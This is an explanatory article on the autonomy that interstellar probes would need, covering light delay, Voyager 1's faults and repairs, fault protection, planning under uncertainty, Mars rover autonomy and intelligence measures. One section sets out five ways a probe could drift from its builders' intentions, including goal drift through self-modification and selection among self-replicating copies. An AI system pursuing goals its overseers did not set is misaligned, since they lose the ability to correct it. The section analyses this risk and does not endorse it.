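# Autonomous interstellar probes: the intelligence and control problems they would require

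## Why a probe to another star must run itself

An autonomous interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that would travel to another star and do useful work there, choosing and carrying out its actions without instructions from people at the time. No such probe exists. Plait (2026), in *What's the point of the interstellar Fermi Explorer mission?*, counts five spacecraft leaving the solar system, all NASA's: Pioneers 10 and 11, Voyagers 1 and 2, and New Horizons. Only the Voyagers have reached interstellar space, and NASA gave none of the five a task at another star.

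The usual first target is Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, which is 4.24 light-years, or about 40 trillion kilometres, away. It is a small red star in the three-star Alpha Centauri system, and it has a planet about the size of Earth. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a command from Earth would take at least 4.24 years to reach a probe there, which makes steering from Earth impossible.

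### Distance, speed and light delay

Voyager 1's engineers already face a mild version of this problem. On 18 November 2026, 49 years after launch, it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. Its light delay, the time a radio or laser signal takes to travel between the probe and Earth, is therefore 24 hours each way. Bhavana Gupta, a power analyst on the mission, says the team must plan every command carefully because confirming that it worked takes about two days (quoted in Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*).

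Voyager 1 had a fault when it passed one light-day from Earth. From 14 November, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026), antennas on Earth were picking up only the probe's carrier wave, with no data on it, and on 19 November engineers were still looking for the cause. Each check took two days because signals needed about a day to travel each way. A month earlier, the probe had lost contact for about 48 hours and regained it without help, which is useful when help from Earth takes so long to arrive.

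Proxima is about 1,550 times as far away as Voyager 1 is now. A probe there would wait about 8.5 years for Earth's answer to a question. The flight times below leave out speeding up and slowing down, and *c* is the speed of light.

| Mission | Cruising speed | Flight time | Wait for a question and its answer at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast laser-driven sail to Proxima | 0.2*c* (60,000 km/s) | about 21 years | about 8.5 years |
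| Slower probe to Proxima | 0.01*c* (3,000 km/s) | 424 years | about 8.5 years |
| Fermi Explorer (proposed) to Alpha Centauri | 23.64 km/s | nearly 80,000 years | just over 12 years, if it had a working radio |

The travel time in the last row is longer than the roughly 54,000 years needed to cover 4.24 light-years at 23.64 km/s because Fermi Explorer is not going to Proxima. Its planners are aiming for the point between the system's two larger stars that both of them orbit. They plan to reach it in 79,500 years, when it will be just over 6 light-years from the Sun.

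If the 0.2*c* probe develops a fault halfway through its flight, 2.12 light-years out, that its onboard software cannot diagnose, its report takes 2.12 years to reach Earth. Even if engineers reply the same day, their signal needs another 3.18 years to catch the probe, which has kept moving. The reply arrives 5.3 years after the probe sent its report, when the probe is three quarters of the way to Proxima. If the fault occurs in the last third of the flight, the reply arrives after the probe has passed the star.

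Control from Earth is even less practical during the encounter itself. McInnes (2026) points out in *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach* that a sail moving at 10 to 20 per cent of the speed of light cannot easily stop. It would pass through its target system in a few days, and at 0.2*c* it would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes. The probe itself would therefore have to choose where to point a camera.

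A probe at another star could still communicate with Earth. A craft that stayed at Proxima for a thousand years could complete about 118 exchanges with its builders, who might use them to send new software or new priorities. But they could not respond in time to anything that was over in less than 8.5 years. The probe would need autonomy because nearly everything that can happen to a spacecraft, such as a failing valve, a dust impact, or an engine burn that ends early, requires action much sooner than that.

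Present-day probes need only modest autonomy because they can get help from mission control. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, note that such a probe may enter safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops its work and protects itself, and that a Mars rover will halt or back away from an obstacle it did not expect. Both then wait for instructions. At Alpha Centauri, waiting would often ruin the mission. A craft that paused for advice when it should have been braking into orbit, for example, would fly past its destination.

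### What stretches a mission to millennia

A 21-year flight is shorter than Voyager's has been, but other missions would last thousands of years, usually because the craft flies slowly. The energy needed to accelerate a kilogram grows with the square of its speed, so each kilogram takes about 400 times as much energy to reach 0.2*c* as to reach 0.01*c*. Designers who want speed therefore shrink the craft to a few grams. A large computer, tools and a means of stopping add mass, which gives designers a strong reason to accept centuries of travel. With the kind of propulsion that exists today, the trip would take tens of thousands of years.

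Distance is also a reason a probe must run itself. McInnes mentions LHS 1140b, a rocky planet with an atmosphere about 48 light-years away. A probe would take 240 years to reach it at 0.2*c* and 4,800 years at 0.01*c*. Once it arrived, sending it a question and receiving the answer would take 96 years, so most of the people who asked would not live to hear the answer.

Once it arrives, a probe might have orders to watch a planet for slow changes in its climate, or to wait for a civilisation to appear, and neither task has a natural end. Or the mission may pass down a chain of copies, with each probe building the next from local material. Suppose, for illustration, that the stars on the route are 5 light-years apart, that the probes fly at 0.01*c*, and that each spends 500 years building its successor. Each flight and build then takes 1,000 years in total, so the tenth copy sets out 10,000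 years after the first probe did. The instructions have to last that whole time, even though no single machine does.

### Sixty years of proposals

In 1960, the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed the first well-known design for a probe that would have to make its own decisions. He suggested that an advanced civilisation might station probes near promising stars, where they would wait for other civilisations to appear and start conversations with them. Each probe would carry a large share of its makers' knowledge and would have to converse without their help, since a radio signal might take centuries to reach them.

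Members of the British Interplanetary Society worked on a more conventional design, Project Daedalus, from 1973 to 1978. Their fusion-powered craft would have flown past Barnard's Star, nearly 6 light-years away, after a journey of about 50 years, with robots aboard to make repairs. In 1980 Robert Freitas adapted the Daedalus design to carry a payload that could set up an industry at the destination and build another craft of the same kind. Such a self-replicating craft is called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of machines that copy themselves. Also in 1980, Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation would pay only for its first probe, whose descendants would explore the Galaxy at no further cost. Since nobody has seen any such probes here, Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists to have sent them.

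These proposals required increasingly capable onboard intelligence but barely described it. Hein and Baxter note that Freitas gave no details of the AI his probe would need, and they found the rest of the literature similarly cursory.

### Four types of probe

Hein and Baxter sorted interstellar probes by what each would have to do alone. One type, the Explorer, follows a science programme that people drew up before launch, in a system that telescopes have already surveyed. People on Earth would set its goals and most of its methods. At Alpha Centauri, it would still have to carry out a complicated sequence of manoeuvres to enter orbit in a double-star system, release smaller probes, coordinate their reports to Earth, and decide which had priority when they needed the same transmitter. It would also make spare parts from stored designs.

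A Philosopher sets its own programme. It would notice something unexpected, form hypotheses and test them, and it might use local material to build instruments, sub-probes or copies of itself. Hein and Baxter give an example from Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels*, in which a probe sees circular structures on a planet, supposes that somebody built them, and later disproves the idea. The probe's builders could not have listed that investigation in advance, but they could set limits, such as planetary protection, the rule that a spacecraft must not contaminate another world with life from Earth.

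The Founder would change the place it reaches, by anything from building a habitat ready for people to altering the conditions of a whole planet. In the most demanding version, the craft carries frozen embryos or stored genetic data, and its machines must raise the first generation of children with no adult to help. An Ambassador handles first contact with another intelligence on humanity's behalf. It must keep humanity safe while observing something like the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule against interfering with other civilisations.

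This classification describes missions rather than machines, and nobody has built a probe for any of them. It is useful because it shows how the demands on the mission specification change from one mission to another. The mission specification is the stored statement, in whatever form, of what the probe should achieve and what it must not do. An Explorer's can be mostly a list of tasks, but an Ambassador's would have to consist largely of principles, because its builders cannot know whom it will meet and could not undo a mistake.

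### Real projects in late 2026

The only group now trying to launch a craft at another star is the Fermi Explorer Mission, a nonprofit announced on 1 September 2026. According to its website, it aims to launch before the end of 2029, spend less than $15 million on design, construction, launch and operation, carry a payload of at least one kilogram in a ten-centimetre cube, and get at least 99 per cent of the way to Alpha Centauri within 80,000 years. The 99 per cent target allows a miss of 0.044 light-years, or roughly 2,800 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

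The whole craft would weigh 100 to 200 kilograms. *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029* (Wall, 2026) reported that the group was asking for donations and already had a proposal from one satellite manufacturer under the cost cap. In late October, *Mankind's first journey to another star set for 2029 launch* (Gibson, 2026) still gave 2029 as the aim. Plait doubts that the mission has much point, since five craft are already leaving the solar system, but he does not dispute that it is feasible. He thinks a shared rocket could bring the cost of the launch itself below $1 million.

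Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) describes how an AI system, the research platform of a laboratory named Physical Superintelligence, found the route by combining known manoeuvres in a way the team had not considered. The craft would first slow down so that its orbit swings close to the Sun, then fire its electric engine on each close pass. Near the Sun, the solar panels receive more light, and a given burst of thrust adds more energy because the craft is moving fast. After about 12 years of this, it would leave the solar system around 2043.

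From then on, Fermi Explorer would only coast. The mission's planners expect to lose contact early, and the craft will lose power once it is away from the Sun. Coasting for 80,000 years takes no intelligence, and with no computer running, the craft could not misread its instructions or come to pursue a different aim. A probe that must work on arrival is harder to build, because its clock, memory, power supply and software all have to survive the journey in a usable state, and the software has to cope with whatever the probe finds. Fermi Explorer could show that a small private group can send an object towards another star for the price of a modest satellite, but it would not show how to build a probe that still works when it gets there.

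In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send a craft about as heavy as a paperclip to Proxima, and pledged $100 million to it. An array of lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a sail carrying the craft to 0.2*c* in ten minutes. About two decades later, the craft would fly past Proxima, observe the star and its planet, and send a signal home. McInnes imagines the onboard AI of such a mission being inactive for decades and then operating for a few days.

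Two accounts of Starshot agree that the project is on hold and that its second, experimental phase has not begun, but they differ on whether it failed. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* quotes an e-mail from the project's executive director, Pete Worden: "We have put the program on hold". The article also reports that most of the $100 million never appeared. Benford (2026), who led Starshot's sail team and so has a stake in the matter, objects strongly to the idea that it failed. He says the first phase was meant to look for obstacles that would rule the scheme out, found credible answers to the main ones at a cost of $25 million, and ended in 2024 with a pause to seek wider support.

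Benford considers the results early-stage concepts that still need experiments. The laboratory work behind them is small in scale. Researchers have combined the beams of tens of lasers and pieced together sail material a few millimetres across, but the mission would need vastly more lasers and sail material metres across. In 2019 Zachary Manchester, a roboticist who worked with Starshot, released 105 postage-stamp-sized satellites into Earth orbit and showed that they could communicate with one another.

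Turyshev et al. (2026) calculate that a swarm of gram-scale sails could return gigapixel images of Proxima's planet, even from a fast flyby. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (2026) reports that Marshall Eubanks and his team still have funding for their own swarm study from NASA's advanced concepts programme, along with a grant from Starshot's communications group. These are design studies, and no one is building an interstellar probe that would function at its destination.

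### Five ways to part from the builders' intentions

Suppose that someone did build one, and that it reached its star in working order. It might still do something other than what its builders meant. This could come about in five ways:

- Corrupted storage: radiation, wear or a copying fault alters the mission specification, or the software that interprets it, so that the probe acts on instructions nobody wrote.
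- Incomplete instructions: the specification survives intact but does not cover the situation, or covers it in terms that lead to an action its builders would have rejected.
- Change through learning: the probe revises its own software in the light of experience, and what it pursues shifts along with what it knows.
- Change in the builders' own wishes: the probe goes on doing exactly what its builders asked while they, or their descendants, come to want something else.
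- Selection among copies: where probes build probes, small differences arise between them, and the variants that leave the most copies become the commonest whether or not they serve the mission.

Goal drift covers only part of this list. It is a change over time in the goals that a probe, or its line of copies, actually pursues. Learning, selection, and damage to the memory that stores the goals can all cause it. A probe with incomplete instructions may go badly wrong without drifting, and a probe whose goals stay the same will be at odds with its builders if they change their minds.

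The risks also differ between missions. Even a simple Explorer on a 21-year flight risks damaged memory and gaps in its orders. Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", which Hein and Baxter retell, describes an extreme case of memory damage. On a 10,000-year voyage, failing components wear away the onboard AI's memory until it forgets its primary mission, and it can continue only because of a last backup. Learning becomes a hazard when the builders allow the software to change after launch, as the builders of a Philosopher almost have to. Hein and Baxter leave open how anyone could be sure of a machine that can rewrite its own measure of success. Selection requires a population of probes that reproduce, so it can't affect a single craft, however long it flies. Given enough time, people at home may change their minds about any mission, and at 0.01*c* the people who hear from Proxima would be some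 seventeen generations removed from those who launched the probe.

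## Making decisions without mission control

All five of those failures would show up in what the probe does, such as where it points its antenna, which instrument it switches off and when it fires its engine. The probe would have to make these decisions itself by repeating six steps: sense, estimate, diagnose, plan, act and check.

### The onboard loop

A probe's antenna may turn slightly away from Earth. The probe's gyroscopes measure how fast it is rotating, and its star tracker, a camera that matches stars in its images to a stored map, measures which way the probe is facing. Every reading has a small error, and a failing sensor may produce large ones.

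The estimating step combines the readings. Suppose the gyroscopes show the antenna 0.10 degrees off target, with a typical error of 0.04 degrees, while the star tracker shows it 0.20 degrees off, with a typical error of 0.02. The Kalman filter, a standard method, weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so the star tracker counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 0.18 degrees, with a typical error slightly smaller than the star tracker's. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the probe's surroundings, such as the position of a planet ahead.

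Next the software has to work out why the craft turned, which requires a model of how each part behaves when it works and when it is broken. If the probe fires a thruster and the gyroscope shows no rotation, for example, the cause could be a stuck valve, a dead power switch or a bad gyroscope. If the star tracker shows no rotation either, the gyroscope is probably sound. If a heater on the same power switch is warm, the switch is working too, which leaves a stuck valve as the likely cause.

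Planning means finding a series of actions that reaches the goal within the craft's limits. Here the probe might use its other thrusters to rotate back before the next transmission is due, without using more power than it has or swinging its camera across the star. It then sends the commands at the right moments and compares the result with its model's prediction. If the two don't match, the probe returns to diagnosis.

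Current spacecraft do sensing, estimation and simple diagnosis on board, but people still do most of the planning and nearly all of the diagnosis of new faults.

### Choosing when the facts are uncertain

However good its sensors, a probe will often be unsure what state it is in. Planning software deals with this by using a belief, which in this technical sense is a list of possible states with a probability for each. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all the states *s*, of the probability *b*(*s*) of each state times the value *U*(*a*, *s*) of taking the action in that state:

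EV(*a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose that a sensor on a propellant line reads below freezing. Sensors of this type often fail, so the software assigns a probability of 0.3 to the line freezing and 0.7 to the sensor being faulty. Heating the line now would take 2 kilowatt-hours from a battery that the probe needs for its observations. If the probe waits and the line does freeze, thawing it will take 6 kilowatt-hours.

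| Action | Cost if the line is freezing (0.3) | Cost if the sensor is faulty (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat now | 2 kWh | 2 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Wait | 6 kWh | 0 | 1.8 kWh |

Waiting has a slightly lower expected energy use than heating, as long as the probability of a freezing line is below one third. But the probe could first run a test by opening a valve briefly and watching the pressure. Suppose the pressure responds sluggishly 80 per cent of the time when a line is freezing and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. After a sluggish response, the probability of a freezing line rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77, and the probe should heat the line. After a normal response, it falls to about 0.09, and the probe should wait. The test reduces expected energy use from 1.8 to about 1 kilowatt-hour, so it is worth running if it uses less than about 0.8 kilowatt-hours.

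These sums leave out the worst case. Suppose that one frozen line in fifty bursts and ends the mission, and that the builders count losing the mission as a loss of 500 kilowatt-hours. Without the test, the expected loss from waiting is then about 4.8 kilowatt-hours, and heating the line is clearly better. Somebody has to choose the figure of 500 before launch rather than measure it, and if they choose badly, the probe will make bad decisions even with every part working.

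Hein and Baxter describe the general problem in similar terms. They treat an agent as a function that takes the history of its actions, observations and rewards so far and returns its next action, and they measure it by the total reward it can expect over its lifetime. A probe that plans for its lifetime has to consider what each action will let it learn and do later. The value *V* of a belief *b* then depends on the values of the beliefs that could follow it:

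*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*b*, *a*) + Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′) ]

Here *R* is the immediate reward the probe can expect, *o* is a possible observation after it acts, and *b*′ is its belief after that observation. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The equation defines the best choice, but computers can solve it exactly only for small problems. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are 100 branches after one step and 10 billion after five. Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead or sample the likelier branches, which gives a good choice but not necessarily the best one.

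Voyager 1's engineers face a real version of the heater problem. The probe's plutonium power source yields about 4 watts less every year, and they expected to have to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027. In September 2026 they postponed that by switching from three devices that help keep the craft warm to three lower-power ones, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission. They had to make all three swaps at once to keep the heat properly distributed, so they could not test one first. They had done the same on Voyager 2 about six weeks earlier, but a lone interstellar probe would have no twin to practise on.

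### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection consists of onboard routines that detect and respond to failures without waiting for instructions from Earth. Most are simple rules. If a reading stays outside its limits for longer than a set time, the software switches to a backup part. If that does not help, or if the fault is serious, the software puts the craft into safe mode.

Voyager 1 went silent for two days in October 2026 and regained contact without help from Earth. NASA JPL reported that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had come on, as the software is designed to ensure. At the end of the month the team still did not know what had caused the loss of contact. The episode shows that a 49-year-old craft can swap thrusters on its own, but not that the swap restored the signal.

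A craft has good reason to stop when something goes wrong, because acting on a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than the original fault. In April 1978, Voyager 2's controllers forgot to send it any commands for a week. Its designers had not allowed for this, and the software, working as written, treated the silence as a sign that the main radio receiver had failed. It switched to the backup, which turned out to be defective. When it later switched back, the main receiver soon failed for good, and Voyager 2 has relied on the defective one ever since.

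Safe mode, however, only gives somebody else time to solve the problem. Close to an important event there may not be enough time, even within the solar system. On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and the craft went into safe mode. Sending a message and getting a reply took about nine hours, and engineers had the craft ready for science again by 7 July. For the flyby itself they had given it a different rule, which was to recover from any fault as well as it could and rejoin its timetable.

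An interstellar probe would need a rule like that for the whole voyage. Suppose a probe flying at 0.01*c* enters safe mode after each year of normal work, on average. Fifty years out, when it is half a light-year from the Sun, each wait for help lasts about a year, so it spends half its time waiting. Near Proxima it would work for about one year in every nine and a half. Its power supply would also decline while it waited. At Voyager's rate of decline, it would lose 34 watts during a single 8.5-year exchange.

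After a fault, it would still make sense for the probe to enter safe mode briefly, to protect itself while it runs tests. But it would need a way to leave safe mode without help from Earth. It could, for example, restart from a protected copy of its software, try different combinations of parts, and then continue whatever work the surviving parts allow. Designers would have to decide in advance how much risk to take at each stage, since a test that could destroy the last working thruster may do more harm than leaving a fault undiagnosed.

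### How engineers repaired Voyager 1

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, though it still received commands and otherwise seemed to be working normally. Engineers suspected the flight data subsystem, the onboard computer that packages data for transmission, but for months they had little information to work with. The first useful clue came on 3 March 2024, when one section of that computer produced a signal unlike the rest of the unreadable stream (NASA, 2024).

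The team sent a command telling the computer to return a copy of its memory. Engineers found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt and traced the damage to a single chip. They could not tell whether the chip had been hit by a particle from space or had worn out after 46 years (NASA, 2024).

The engineers couldn't repair the chip, so they decided to move the code it had held. No free space in the memory was large enough for all of it, so they cut the code into sections and stored these in different places. They changed the sections so that they would still work together, and corrected the references to them elsewhere in the memory. On 18 April they sent the part that packages engineering data. The signal took 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April they saw that the change had worked.

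On 19 May the team sent a command to restart the science data. According to NASA JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024), two of the four instruments resumed normal work at once and the other two needed more attention. By June, after about seven months of repair, all four were sending usable data.

The same repair would take more than 25 years at Proxima, even if every command worked the first time. It needed at least three exchanges, which would take 8.5 years each at that distance: one to obtain the copy of the memory, one to restore the engineering data and one to restore the science data.

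A modern probe could do much of this work on board. Computers on Earth routinely detect damaged storage and move data elsewhere, and software can adjust a program's internal references when the program moves. A probe with spare memory and an intact copy of its code could do the same. Noticing the fault might be harder. Voyager 1 kept transmitting because nothing aboard compared the outgoing data with what a receiver should expect. A probe would need to decode a sample of its own transmissions, preferably on a separate computer, and treat gibberish as a fault. Even then, it could repair only the parts its builders had designed it to inspect and change.

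Voyager 1's current outage, in which only its carrier wave reaches Earth, looks like the same problem as in 2023. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 27 November NASA was still trying to diagnose the fault. The carrier narrows the search because, as Jspace News points out, it could not reach Earth unless the transmitter and antenna were working and the computer that controls the craft's direction were keeping the antenna aimed at Earth. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, that she was confident the data would return soon. She may be right, but a similar symptom could have a different cause this time.

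### What spacecraft have already decided for themselves

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a technology-testing probe then nearly 100 million kilometres from Earth. The program divided the loop much as described above. A planner turned a few high-level goals into a timed schedule, and an executive carried it out. A diagnosis system called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the craft's parts, looked for the most likely fault that would explain the readings, and proposed a way round it.

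Engineers then simulated faults to test the program. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a misleading sensor, and switched to a steering method that did not need a stuck thruster. A real fault occurred early in the experiment, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on time because two parts of its software were each waiting for the other. Ground tests had not revealed this timing flaw. People on Earth stopped the experiment, found the cause and ran the remaining tests a few days later. Remote Agent could diagnose faults in the spacecraft, but it had no comparable model of its own software.

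Mars rovers have since put autonomy to daily use, though only for narrow tasks. Software called AEGIS picks rocks for them to study. Scientists decide in advance what is worth looking for by choosing properties such as size and brightness. The software then finds the outlines of rocks in a camera image, scores each rock on those properties, and aims an instrument at the one with the highest score. Raymond Francis, who led its introduction on the Curiosity rover, and his colleagues reported in 2017 that it hit the kind of target they wanted 93 per cent of the time. They estimated that aiming blindly would have done so 24 per cent of the time.

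Perseverance, a NASA rover that landed in 2021, steers itself. Its AutoNav system makes a height map of the ground ahead from camera images, compares possible paths and chooses one. Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026) reports that the rover now makes nearly all its drives without direct human control. By 11 October 2026 it had covered more than 45 kilometres, the longest distance any rover has driven on another world (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026).

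The rover can also reschedule its own tasks. A schedule written on Earth has to allow extra time in case tasks overrun, so a rover that finishes one early wastes time and energy waiting for the next. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the rover's On Board Planner, which reduces this waste by making scheduling decisions on the spot. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner, delivered in late 2023, has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. If the planner produces a poor schedule, the rover's team can still correct it the next day.

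In December 2025, language models planned drives on Mars for the first time. JPL's engineers gave Anthropic's Claude models orbital images, ground-slope data, and material from their years of driving rovers. The models identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a route as a series of waypoints. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover followed the plans for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

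The models ran on Earth, however, and people checked their commands before sending them to Mars. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the drivers made only minor changes. One of these split the route more precisely at a narrow corridor, where ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples more clearly than the images the models had seen. The company, which has an interest in the result, adds that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve their route-planning time. The drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan in a place where people have years of experience. They do not test whether such a model could run on a probe's own computer or catch its own mistakes without human review.

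Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company plans to fly a short mission without mission control. Its spacecraft, Autonomy-1, would complete the mission after separation "without a single command from the ground". The company's claim that this would be a first needs some qualification. Sputnik 1, which carried a transmitter but no receiver, also worked without commands in 1957, though it had almost nothing to decide. If Autonomy-1 flies, the interesting results will be how many real choices it had to make and how it handled faults. AstroForge's previous spacecraft, Odin, lost contact with Earth soon after its launch in February 2025.

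### A flyby at a fifth of light speed

A flyby of Proxima at 0.2*c* would compress the whole loop into minutes. The probe would cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in a fifth of a second. Suppose that it passes a million kilometres from an Earth-sized planet with a camera whose mirror is 10 centimetres wide, which is generous for a craft of a few grams. The physics of light limits the detail such a camera can see:

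| Time before closest approach | Distance to planet | Smallest visible detail | Details across the planet's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 150 million km | about 900 km | 14 |
| 4 minutes | 15 million km | about 90 km | 140 |
| 17 seconds | 1.4 million km | about 9 km | 1,500 |
| 0 | 1 million km | about 6 km | 2,100 |

The probe would capture nearly all the fine detail within about half a minute of closest approach, before or after. The builders could not write an exact timetable for that minute, because an error of one second in the arrival time, after 21 years of flight, would put the probe 60,000 kilometres from its expected position. The probe would have to find the planet in its own images, correct its estimated position, and adjust its sequence of observations to fit. At closest approach the planet would sweep across its view at 3.4 degrees per second. If the camera did not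 turn to follow, any exposure longer than a ten-thousandth of a second would blur the finest details.

The closest precedent is NASA's DART spacecraft, which deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. Its onboard software took over aiming about four hours before impact, distinguished the roughly 160-metre-wide asteroid from its larger companion, and steered the craft into it at about 6 kilometres per second. The interstellar probe would be moving 10,000 times as fast, and its builders would know much less about its target.

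The probe might also have to choose between targets. Suppose its images reveal an unknown moon half an hour before the flyby, and it has time to photograph either the moon or the planet in detail. Its builders have rated good pictures of the planet at 100 points, of an airless moon at 20 and of a moon with an atmosphere at 500. If the probability of an atmosphere is 0.1, photographing the moon has an expected value of 68 points, so the probe should photograph the planet. If a quick measurement of the moon's light raises the probability to 0.3, the expected value rises to 164 and the probe should photograph the moon instead. It could make that calculation in a fraction of a second, but recognising that a faint dot is a moon, and that a dip in its light might mean air, requires the kind of scientific reasoning covered in the next section.

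After the flyby, the probe would have to decide what to send home first. If it has taken 1,000 images of 10 megabits each and can transmit 100 bits per second, sending everything will take just over three years, and the transmitter may fail before then. A sensible rule is to rank data by expected scientific value per bit. Small versions of all 1,000 images, at a hundredth of the full size, would take 12 days to send, and full versions of the best 20 would take another 23. But a rule that favors sharp pictures of clouds and coastlines will rank an unexplained smudge near the bottom. If scientists on Earth noticed the smudge in a small image sent right after the flyby and immediately requested the full version, their request would reach the probe about 10.6 years after the encounter. The probe could respond only if it had kept every full image and its receiver still worked.

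## How much intelligence an unknown planetary system demands

An unexplained smudge would matter even more for a probe that could stop, because it would have years to find out what the smudge was. The voyage should be easier than the exploration. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, reviewed AI for interstellar missions in *Progress in Aerospace Sciences*. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* quotes his view that the complexity of the flight "pales" beside that of the encounter. According to the article, existing AI can handle most of the navigation and control on the way, but Ellery thinks exploring the destination will take near-human abilities.

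During the cruise, a probe maintains hardware that its builders understood, in surroundings that barely change. At the target, it must interpret things that nobody has designed or seen up close.

### A dark patch that fades after flares

Suppose a probe has braked into orbit around Proxima's planet, with enough fuel left to change its speed by 500 metres per second in total. Its builders told it to look for oxygen as a sign of life, and it has found some. But a dead planet could have oxygen too, because ultraviolet light from a red star can split water vapour, and the hydrogen then escapes into space while the oxygen stays behind.

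The camera also shows a dark patch on the ground that fades after each of the star's flares and returns over several weeks. The mission specification doesn't cover such patches, and every reading is within its limits, so nothing triggers fault protection. To flag the patch as unusual, the software needs some model of how a lifeless planet would look.

Next it needs explanations. Flares might be killing dark-coloured organisms, bleaching a mineral, or disturbing the camera. The probe can check the camera for almost nothing by turning slightly, so that the patch falls on a different part of the detector. Suppose this rules the camera out, and the software assigns a probability of 0.1 to life and 0.9 to the mineral. It then has two useful tests:

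| Test | Fuel used | Chance of a positive result if alive | Chance if mineral | Probability of life after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time how the patch returns after flares | none | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Take a detailed spectrum from a lower orbit | 200 m/s | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The timing test works because living things multiply, so a living patch should return slowly at first and then faster. *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (Ellery, 2023) weighs such evidence by dividing the chance of the result if the hypothesis is true by its chance if the hypothesis is false. For a positive result, this ratio is 7 for the timing test and 6 for the spectrum. If both tests come out positive, and neither result depends on the other, the probability of life rises to 0.82. The probe should start with the timing test, which takes only a few months. Landing would resolve more of the uncertainty,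 but it would use the rest of the fuel and might contaminate the planet.

Computers have done this arithmetic for decades. Writing the list of explanations is much harder, and the arithmetic can't make up for a bad list. If the patch is a chemical reaction that speeds up as it spreads, and the list leaves that out, the probe will calculate an unjustified 82 per cent probability of life.

The probe might also need a tool it doesn't have. Life on Earth builds many of its molecules in only one of two mirror-image forms, which gives reflected light a faint circular polarization that a special filter can detect. An Explorer could make the filter only if its builders had stored the design, whereas a Philosopher would have to work out that it needed one. New tools also carry risks. Hein and Baxter point out that a probe that built itself a larger telescope could shift its centre of mass, burn more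 fuel as a result and wear out sooner.

### Goertzel's measure of intelligence

To compare the abilities that different probes would need, Hein and Baxter borrowed a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defined "pragmatic general intelligence" as achieving complex goals in complex environments:

Π(π) = Σ *ν*(μ) × *γ*(*g*, μ) × *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, *g* a goal and *T* a period of time. *V* is how well the agent is expected to achieve that goal in that environment over that period, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *ν* reflects how likely the environment is, and the weight *γ* reflects how much the goal counts in that environment. The agent's score, Π, is the sum of the weighted values of *V* over all the combinations.

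A single total can hide poor performance on an individual goal. In Hein and Baxter's example, an agent with an expected score of 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one with 0.4 on one goal and zero on the other. A probe could score well overall and still be very bad at entering orbit, which would end the mission. The weights would also be partly guesswork, since nobody has visited the planetary system.

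Hein and Baxter use the measure to argue that an Explorer's score falls towards zero as its target becomes less like the solar system. The AI they describe combines pattern recognition, trained in advance, with a search routine whose objectives never change. They assume that such a system earns almost no reward in any environment far enough from its training. Their conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, since a less familiar target puts more of the measure's weight on environments where the system earns almost nothing.

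So everything depends on how a system performs in unfamiliar places. Suppose that familiar environments carry 90 per cent of the weight near home but only 20 per cent at the target:

| System | *V* in familiar places | *V* in unfamiliar places | Score near home | Score at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and narrow | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Generalises | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Learns on site, during a flyby | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
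| Learns on site, over 50 years | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

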